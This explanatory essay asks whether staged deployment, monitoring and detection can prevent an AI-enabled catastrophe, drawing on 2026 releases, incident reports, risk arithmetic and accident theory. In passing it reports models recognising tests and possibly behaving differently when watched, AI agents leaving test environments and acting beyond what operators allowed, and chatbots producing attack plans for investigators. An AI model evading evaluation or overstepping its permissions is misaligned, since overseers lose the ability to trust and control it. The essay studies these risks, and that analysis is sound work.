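# Can staged deployment and detection prevent an AI-enabled catastrophe?

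## What the question means and the background it needs

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide who may use each new model and when. The decision is hard for a model that finds security flaws in software better than nearly all human experts, because engineers can use it to repair flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them. The US developer Anthropic had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

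Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations that look after important software. If it had sold the model to everyone, attackers would have got it on the same day as defenders. Keeping the model locked away would have left the flaws open until another developer's model found them, and Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long. This limited release is a form of staged deployment, in which a developer gives a model to successively wider groups of users and decides between stages whether to continue, change something or stop.

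Some people think AI will cause or enable a catastrophe before anyone understands how one could happen. Others think staged deployment, combined with close monitoring and early fixes, can prevent one. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they don't always mean the same thing by "catastrophe", "unavoidable" and "understood".

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI-enabled harm means an event with very many deaths, or damage on a national scale, that AI caused or made materially easier. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) grades crises as national, global catastrophic or existential. The definition above covers all three grades, so readers can take the question seriously without believing that AI might end the human species.

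Causation is harder to establish. To say that AI made an attack "materially easier" is to compare it with what the same attackers could have done without AI, and investigators rarely know that. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they deceived an employee and then used one of the company's own AI tools on the way to its funds. But Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, quote a security executive, Joshua Saxe, who thought North Korea's hackers, the main suspects, "could have done this pre-A.I." He added that AI now lets many more people attempt such a theft. The theft was too small to count as a catastrophe anyway, since it was one company's loss and Binance says it has replenished 98% of the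 affected assets. A comparable attack on a country's payment system might be large enough and still leave AI's contribution in dispute.

Two weeks later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flight departures across the country, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. Microsoft's email and office services had begun to fail a day earlier. Many people suspected an attack. *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of one. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* quotes the head of the FAA as reporting "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Microsoft blamed a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July.

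Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to organisations hurrying to repair flaws that AI tools had found. If he is right, AI contributed to a nationwide disruption without anyone misusing a model or any model disobeying instructions. The evidence is thin so far, because Warner was offering an interpretation and the FAA's investigators were still looking for the root cause. A day of cancelled flights is also not a catastrophe in any useful sense of the word.

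### Two routes to it

In misuse, people deliberately cause harm with a model's help, for instance by using it to find a way into a power grid's control systems. In unauthorized action, an AI agent (a model with tools and permission to carry out multi-step tasks by itself) causes harm its operators did not want by doing something they did not allow.

Developers plan for both deliberate misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the models themselves. In November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its statement that the safeguards address deliberate misuse as well as "unauthorized actions by models during otherwise legitimate work".

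A remedy for one route may do nothing for the other. Identity checks can keep criminals away from a dangerous model, but they do not restrain an agent that works for an honest customer, or one in internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. In 2026 agents left their developers' test environments and entered outside systems with no criminal customer involved. Mengesha and colleagues also plan for AI-enabled concentration of power, which is a different problem insofar as it could happen gradually, without any single event.

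### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

A person who calls a catastrophe unavoidable may mean that it is certain in the long run, because every year carries some chance of one and the risk accumulates. They may instead be predicting that, under present incentives, all developers will keep releasing too early until somebody changes the rules, because a developer that holds back loses ground to one that does not. Or they may mean only that nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

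Nobody can reduce the risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe to zero, but that settles very little, because the same is true of the risks from dams and airliners. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary aim of risk management as bringing the likelihood and severity of harm down to an acceptable level. Anthropic's chief executive takes the same view of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never precisely zero. He also sells the technology, so his confidence deserves some discount, but his position is coherent, as some simple arithmetic shows.

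Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% this year and halves every year. It never reaches zero, but the chances for all future years add up to no more than 2%, so the catastrophe is improbable even over an unlimited future. Concluding that it is certain to happen eventually requires a further premise, such as that the yearly chance stays above some fixed floor. That premise may be true of AI, but it has to be argued for separately.

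Mengesha and colleagues write that, without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure to keep pace with rivals tends to outweigh voluntary restraint. One can agree and still think the catastrophe avoidable, because legislators can supply verification and enforcement. Amodei concedes that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom", and he proposes legislation on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development. Governments may not pass such laws in time, but even pessimism about the politics would not make the catastrophe certain, which is what the long-run argument claims it is.

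So a person can accept that the risk will never be zero and reject the two stronger claims without contradicting herself.

### "Before its mechanisms are understood"

A mechanism is the chain of causes that produces a harm. For the purpose of prevention, people understand a mechanism when they know enough about it to interrupt it, even if they lack a full theory. They may foresee a type of disaster for years without understanding its mechanism in this sense.

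British pandemic planners anticipated the right kind of event but were wrong about how it would spread. An influenza pandemic stood at the top of the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the preparations did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, which became a defining feature of COVID-19. Isolating the visibly ill can stop a disease that only they pass on, but it leaves much of the transmission intact if people who feel well spread the disease too.

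Of the two routes, misuse is better understood. Security engineers know well how an attacker can use a software flaw to disable a hospital's computers. AI changes how fast such an attack is, what it costs and how many people can carry it out. Engineers know much less about why or when an AI agent will set aside a limit its operators gave it. Knowledge about misuse is still modest, however. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating it "immature" and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

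### Models, safeguards and detection

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore inspect the traffic, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, including by training the model to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the weights once they have been downloaded. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and may be hosted or open-weight.

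Safeguards are measures that keep a model from doing harm. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, confine it to a closed environment, or limit who may use it. The developer can also run a misuse classifier, a program that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. Safeguards can make a model less useful for legitimate work, because a defender's request often looks like an attacker's. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its GPT-6.2 models and admitted that this made them less useful than their predecessor for permitted security work.

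Trusted access, which gives only vetted users the model or its less restricted version, is one way to reduce that drawback. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that the model went first to a small number of approved customers. Vetting helps protect against misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which helps protect against unauthorized action. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, again with early access for eligible customers (ETV Bharat, *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం*, 2026).

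Developers use capability evaluations, usually before release, to test whether a model can do something dangerous. After release, they monitor for people or agents who are doing it. Companies also monitor models during internal deployment, before outsiders have access. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* lists close monitoring at that stage.

Both kinds of detection have blind spots. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two new models, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Monitoring covers only models running on the developer's own computers, so the developer can't see how people use an open-weight model on a private machine.

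### Three assumptions

The case for staged deployment rests on three assumptions. The first is that developers will detect a danger while they can still act, through testing, monitoring or a warning shot (a limited harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger in time). The second is that diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers, open-weight models and ordinary hardware, will be slow enough for defenders to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". The third is that competition will leave a developer able to wait when it finds something alarming.

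Strength in one part of this approach does not easily make up for weakness in another. A company may detect a danger perfectly and still release the model because a rival is about to release one. It may also hold a model back for a year and gain nothing, if an open-weight model with the same capabilities appears after six months and nobody has used the time to repair anything.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

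Developers say their leading models are now highly capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model with this rating, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without a human directing every stage. OpenAI rates the models "High", one level lower, in biology and chemistry, where outside evaluators disagree about the trend. thezvi reports that one group found large improvements and another found a mixture of gains and losses. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that, in independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 full attempts, although it ran without the public safeguards, faced no active defenders and had some extra access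 because of a technical error. Infobae reports that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular. No publicly known event, including the Binance theft and the November outages, meets the definition of catastrophic AI-enabled harm. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports that one security company followed about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026 and found no attack that AI had run from start to finish. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.

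## The argument that repeated risk makes a catastrophe certain

Someone who claims that a catastrophe is certain in the long run may be called a determinist. The determinist's argument is based on the idea that people will run the same risk again and again, and it does not depend on any particular theory of how AI goes wrong. It has five premises.

1. AI models will exist that make a catastrophe materially easier to bring about.
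2. Many people, companies and states will have such models.
3. Some of them will try to do harm, or will be careless.
4. No safeguard is perfect, so every attempt or lapse has some chance of ending in catastrophe.
5. The attempts and lapses will go on without end.
6. So a catastrophe will come sooner or later.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a similar argument, which she calls common in some AI safety circles. AI is advancing in fields such as coding and scientific research, and at some point it could make massively harmful attacks much easier. The world has enough bad actors that somebody will attempt one. Society cannot currently prevent such attacks reliably, and a single one could kill thousands or millions. The argument concludes that only a strict regime to keep these models from spreading can manage the risk. Toner thinks the premises are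 basically right but rejects the conclusion, because she would rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. Her premise about defences concerns those that exist now, whereas Premise 4 above covers every defence anyone will ever build. The argument above also requires that defences never improve much. Toner doesn't claim that, though she concedes that if progress is very fast, or defences prove too hard to build, catastrophic attacks may be unavoidable.

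The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagined that physicists had found a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Hardly anybody wants to destroy a city, but among billions some do, and a few of them would be enough to destroy civilisation if the bomb were that easy to make.

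Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary so much that somebody always wants to cause such devastation. Bostrom describes a way out through much more intrusive policing and much stronger global governance. Many people would find it repellent, and governments may never take it, but because it exists, he is not asserting premise 6. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks that nobody could reasonably be confident it is false.

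The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can neither understand how AI models work nor predict what they will do, so any method of controlling them will work only with some probability. Tamlyn Hunt, who summarises his case in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, adds that a system far cleverer than people would exploit any remaining weakness in those controls, however small. The argument depends mostly on Hunt's addition, which applies to unauthorized action by a future system, not to a criminal using a chatbot.

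Yampolskiy himself is slightly less absolute. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which is very bleak but means effort can still change the odds. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a safeguard is either good enough or not.

### How well the record supports the premises

The first premise already looks close to true for hacking, because OpenAI rates its newest models Critical in cybersecurity. It is less clearly true for biology, where evaluators disagree.

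There is good evidence for the third. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper Toner was answering, cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, found that the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Homeland Security Newswire article that published the account, says such cases have not yet reached the level of mass-casualty attacks.

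But people who want to cause a massacre may not be able to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government was preoccupied with the threat of terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists went on to produce only crude weapons of low lethality, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, which says AI and synthetic biology will probably change this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

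Two decades without such a massacre are not very reassuring. If the risk had been 14% every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of getting through twenty years without one. The record makes a yearly risk much above 14% hard to believe, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 0.1%, and most of it predates the models that people are now worried about.

Premise 4 is true but vague. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This is a poor result, but someone would still have to carry out such a plan, and a model's refusal is only one of several barriers to an attack.

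Suppose a developer has three barriers, each of which stops 90% of dangerous requests. If the barriers fail independently, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. If every request that gets past one barrier also gets past the others, one in ten gets past all three. Premise 4 holds in both cases because no barrier is perfect, but the risk is a hundred times higher in the second.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

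Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and suppose it never changes. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A risk of 1% a year sounds tolerable, but it gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
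|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The determinist is right that every row approaches 100% over a long enough period. This matters because people are bad at sensing the difference between a small risk taken once and a small risk taken every year.

If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every five years, rather than every year as in the earlier example, it falls by about 13% a year. The yearly risks for the whole of the future then add up to about 7.7%. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is slightly lower, about 7.5%, because the sum counts a future with two catastrophes twice. All five premises can hold in this case even though a catastrophe will probably never happen, so the argument needs a sixth premise about how the yearly risk changes over time.

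That premise has an exact mathematical form. As long as no single year makes a catastrophe certain, the chance of escaping forever is above zero if the yearly risks have a finite sum, and zero if they don't. A catastrophe can therefore be certain even if the risk falls every year. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and a catastrophe is mathematically certain. But its chance doesn't reach one half for about 10^30 years, and the universe is little more than 10^10 years old, so this kind of certainty is not a practical reason to worry.

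Catastrophe can still be likely when the yearly risks have a finite sum. A risk of 5% a year that lasts for thirty years and then vanishes gives a 79% chance of catastrophe. For anyone alive today, the level of the risk over the next few decades matters more than its limit at infinity. The dispute is about whether the yearly risk falls, how soon and how fast.

Nobody knows the starting value either. The 1% in these examples is only an illustration. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main difficulty, which is that analysts have not thought of many of the possible catastrophes and so cannot assign them probabilities. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers with long experience of environmental controversies urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking figures for catastrophic risk. They suspect that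 the new dangers resemble old ones more than people admit. This ignorance doesn't favour either side, since a danger that nobody has listed could make the true figure higher than any estimate, while a chain of events that looks plausible on paper may fail at the first step.

The figure also depends on the size of the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public considered the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and, separately, of a smaller AI harm event. Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. A person can be nearly sure that an AI-enabled disaster will kill a thousand people but doubt that a catastrophe on either of these larger scales will ever happen. Determinists sometimes use evidence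 for the smaller event to claim that the larger one is certain.

### Whether the trials are independent

The simple formula assumes that every year carries the same independent risk. One reason this may be wrong is that people don't know what the yearly risk is. Suppose there is an even chance that it is 2% forever and an even chance that it is zero. The average is 1%, as before, but the chance of a catastrophe within a century is now 43% instead of 63%, and over an unlimited future it never exceeds 50%. Each year without a catastrophe also makes the zero-risk case a little more likely. Anyone who claims that a catastrophe is certain has to rule out that case, and an average risk of 1% doesn't do that.

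Attempts within a year may also be linked. If a thousand independent attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all depend on the same weakness in the same model, so that either all of them work or none does, that chance is only 0.1%, but a thousand attacks would then succeed together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure may fail together in this way. Linked attempts make disasters rarer but larger than the simple formula suggests, which is not reassuring when the concern is catastrophe.

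*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. The paper concludes that more conflicts outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm, partly because all three factors can rise together. It stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain, especially for biological attacks.

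Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate underestimates the expected number of successes when both are higher in the same years. Suppose a peaceful year has 10 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a year of conflict has 20 attempts, each with a 0.2% chance. If half the years are of each kind, the expected number of successes is 0.025 a year, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.0225. The gap is modest here, but it widens when the bad years are much worse than the good ones.

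Attackers also learn from failures. Former Boko Haram members told their interviewer that they had used AI to study attacks that had gone wrong. Defenders study failed attacks too, and fix the weaknesses those attacks exposed. Either side may learn faster, so learning from failures gives no general reason to expect the risk to rise or fall.

The yearly chances of avoiding a catastrophe can be multiplied without assuming that the years are independent if each year's risk, p, is defined as the chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened so far. The formula is then exact, but p can differ from year to year. Without a justification for treating p as constant, the formula doesn't show that a catastrophe is eventually certain.

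### The reply that risk depends on choices

Amodei rejects the picture of AI as dice with fixed odds. He thinks the risk that people misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk that people lose control of a model depends, in his view, on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI should be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and he proposes laws to make companies take the right precautions.

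This is a good reply to anyone who thinks p is fixed whatever people do, but a weaker one to a determinist who thinks people will choose badly. Amodei himself describes a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and good choices by most of them don't cancel a bad choice by one.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his co-authors gave a more detailed version of the reply in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the decisions that could have led to it. The paper does this for a first major terrorist attack with AI's help, whether cyber, biological or chemical. It examines what current evidence suggests about how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, at different points in a model's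 life, could contribute. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may occur.

A prediction about how the first attack will happen has the advantage of being falsifiable, since a first attack that came about in some other way would refute it. The claim that a catastrophe will come "sooner or later" lacks this advantage, because no decade without one could refute it.

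In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper explains that the team counts an event as "major" if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. They chose these figures because some frontier AI laws use similar ones. This threshold is far lower than the one for catastrophic AI-enabled harm. The Binance theft would have exceeded the financial threshold six times over if it had been terrorism and if anyone had shown that AI was decisive.

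Casper predicts that the harm will probably come through cyber, biological or chemical means, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch most closely. He also predicts that the model involved will probably be either an open-weight model or a hosted frontier model with poor safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can use refusal training and misuse classifiers, leave dangerous material out of the training data, monitor longer sequences of actions, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. Casper says these safeguards are not perfect even together, but he knows of no attack that defeats them when a developer implements them all to the highest current standard.

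The GAO's findings are hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps the four companies were not using the full set, or perhaps Casper overestimates what it can do. In the first case, the chatbots failed because of somebody's choices, as one would expect from the pre-mortem.

If he is right, developers largely determine the yearly risk from hosted models, which counts against any premise that the risk must stay above a fixed minimum. But this covers only part of the problem, since Casper thinks open-weight models are much harder to protect. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking an essential step lowers the risk on one route to disaster, but that nobody can assess the total risk without examining the other routes.

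### The determinist's answer

A determinist can accept the whole pre-mortem and still ask why anyone expects the mistakes to stop, since developers, distributors and governments already know about many of them. In November 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosted about 7,000 models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. Eleven months later, Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a search would turn up 15,000. The two counts may not match exactly in method, and most of these models are probably far too weak to help with a catastrophe. But the number roughly doubled while Casper, one of the field's better-known researchers, was publicly warning about it.

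According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", some complex systems will produce accidents however careful their operators are. This gives people who think a catastrophe is certain another reason to doubt that good intentions will be enough.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, is among those who want to prevent a disaster but expect one anyway. In an interview by Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he predicts that an incident involving rogue AI will kill people and that the American and Chinese leaders will negotiate only afterwards. His example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. In that scenario, the risk falls because governments act, but they act only after the catastrophe.

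When the Harvard Gazette asked Casper, who helped write the pre-mortem, whether a major event is inevitable, he also conceded, "Something's eventually going to happen." He thinks the danger may already be here, or may be months or a year or two away. He then describes risk management as making very bad incidents less frequent and easier to endure. These views are compatible, because an attack that kills 60 people can be nearly inevitable while the chance of one that kills 60,000 still depends heavily on what people do.

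Recurring mistakes are good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about the long run, because a mistake can recur and still become less dangerous. The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious attempts and lapses multiplied by the chance that each one leads to catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 1% this year and the number of attempts and lapses doubles every year. If better defences cut the chance that each one leads to catastrophe by 60% a year, the yearly risk shrinks by a fifth each year, and the total risk over all future years is about 5%. If they cut it by only 40% a year, the yearly risk grows by a fifth each year, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within 15 years.

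## Harms whose causes nobody understood beforehand

Better defences can reduce the yearly risk only if somebody knows what to defend against. The sociologists Charles Perrow and John Downer have argued that some accidents go unforeseen even when competent people search carefully for problems. If their argument applies to AI, it will cause some harm through mechanisms that nobody had identified.

### Normal accidents

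Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from the small faults that every large technical system contains at any given moment, such as a stuck valve, a burnt-out bulb or a label hanging in front of a gauge. Engineers tolerate these faults because each is harmless alone and nobody could remove them all. But a system with millions of interacting parts allows billions of combinations of faults, and Perrow argued that sooner or later one of them will be disastrous.

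*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells his main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this to the operators. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator gave a false reading. None of these faults was remarkable, but together they left the operators unable to work out the reactor's condition in time.

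Perrow thought such accidents most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly and automatically, so people have little time to step in. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since one department can collapse without bringing down another, and an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

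According to Perrow's theory, the faults look like ordinary wear until they combine, so even a good manager gets no warning. Investigators learn little afterwards, because the same combination will probably never recur. The only complete defence is not to build the system. However, Perrow did not think most disasters were of this kind. By "normal" he meant inevitable, not common, and he excluded the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

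### Flight 243 and epistemic accidents

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land.

Boeing's engineers knew that fuselages crack with age, but they had good reasons not to expect this. Cracks grew slowly, so they expected inspectors to find one long before it became dangerous. They had also divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps at the edges to stop a tear from spreading. If a panel failed, it was supposed to flap open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches.

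They tested these beliefs by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because they expected the worst tear to come from a broken engine blade. The skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the cycles in the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks.

The test fuselage had been new, well bonded and dry, but the aircraft that failed was 19 years old and had always operated in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had bonded badly. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and strained the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes. The cracks then suddenly joined into a single tear longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not contain.

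Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technological belief that was false even though people had sound reasons to hold it. He argues that better discipline would not have removed the problem, because every test leaves out something about the world, and engineers must use their existing theories to decide what to leave out. A fully realistic test of the 737 would have taken decades and hundreds of aircraft.

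The official investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance, and Downer admits that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation. Many accidents do have conventional explanations. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the loss of a panel from an Alaska Airlines 737 in 2024 to a simple, preventable error.

Downer is more hopeful than Perrow about what happens after the first accident. An epistemic accident is likely to recur because every machine built on the same false belief shares the weakness, but investigators can learn from it for the same reason. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 because their square windows concentrated stress at the corners. Engineers found the cause after the second crash and changed the windows' shape. After Flight 243, they revised their understanding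 of fatigue and their maintenance methods, and Downer reports no similar accident since. He expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative systems, and this risk is one reason aircraft makers change their designs so cautiously.

### The case for well-run organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were less pessimistic than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where complicated and dangerous operations have very few accidents, and looked for what these organisations had in common. In their view, which became known as high-reliability theory, training, backup systems and close attention to small errors can make even hazardous systems very safe.

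The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two camps in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. After examining the near misses, he concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the high-reliability camp. A good safety record may be partly due to luck, and organisations have reasons to play down their own close calls.

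In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), Downer argues that regulators predict the effects of backup systems imperfectly. Backups provide much less protection if they tend to fail together, and the same is true of an AI developer's barriers.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans do. According to Downer, few scholars deny that normal accidents exist, and the argument is mostly about how many there are. Good management can prevent a large share of accidents even if it can't prevent them all. Whether it can prevent a catastrophe depends on how large the remaining accidents can be.

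### Whether AI fits either theory

Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its context, its instructions, the tools people connect to it and the other systems it interacts with. A company in which hundreds of agents pass work to one another therefore looks complex in Perrow's sense. It is also tightly coupled if those agents can change live systems faster than the staff can read what they are doing. But the company can loosen the coupling by delaying large changes, requiring a person's approval or keeping one group of agents away from another group's systems. A nuclear engineer has less freedom to do this, because the physics of the reactor determines how fast events unfold.

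Downer's theory fits the models themselves better. Aircraft engineers design a fuselage part by part and have a theory of how each part behaves. AI developers train a model as a whole and learn what it will do mainly by testing it. They therefore face the problem Boeing faced with its test fuselage, but without an equivalent of fracture mechanics, the science of how metal cracks. A fuselage also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas OpenAI has found signs that its models sometimes recognise a test.

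Aviation became safe partly through long experience with designs that changed slowly. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a process of fifty, sixty or seventy years. OpenAI, by contrast, announced the successor to GPT-6 Cyber less than a month after releasing it. Downer has argued that engineers' methods for managing reliability in aviation are highly specific to that field, so anyone who wants to use them for AI would need to show that the same conditions hold.

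Boeing's engineers had a well-founded belief about the 737 that turned out to be false, but AI developers often know they have no such belief about their models, and this difference matters for responsibility. A company that admits its tests may not predict how a model will behave, and releases the model anyway, knows it is taking a chance, even if the details of any misbehavior surprise everyone. Downer worries that people will use the idea of an epistemic accident to escape blame. AI companies would be especially tempted to do so, though the excuse would be especially weak in their case.

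### Blocking a harm without understanding the model

People may not know why a model acts as it does, or they may not know how a harm would unfold, and not knowing the second is usually more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent controls a turbine in a power station and sometimes orders it to spin too fast, and nobody can explain why. Engineers still know that spinning too fast tears a turbine apart. A mechanical device that cuts off the steam above a certain speed prevents the damage, whether the order came from a flaw in training, a hacker or a typing error.

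Understanding why a model behaves as it does doesn't ensure that its developer will foresee the harm that behavior causes. For example, a developer might know exactly why its model recommends the same software repair to every customer, but not foresee that the repair will ground a country's airliners.

Similar barriers are possible against misuse. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a terrorist who uses a model to help make a toxic substance, and suggest that a suspicious request could prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the necessary materials. The agencies would need to know that the attack depends on a laboratory, but not how the model produced its answer.

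So people might still be able to prevent a catastrophe even if, as Yampolskiy claims, they cannot understand AI models. Not understanding them would make prevention harder, because a capable agent might find a way round the barrier or disable it. The turbine's cut-off is reliable partly because no software can reach it.

### Learning early or learning late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favouring technologies and policies that people can still correct after discovering a mistake.

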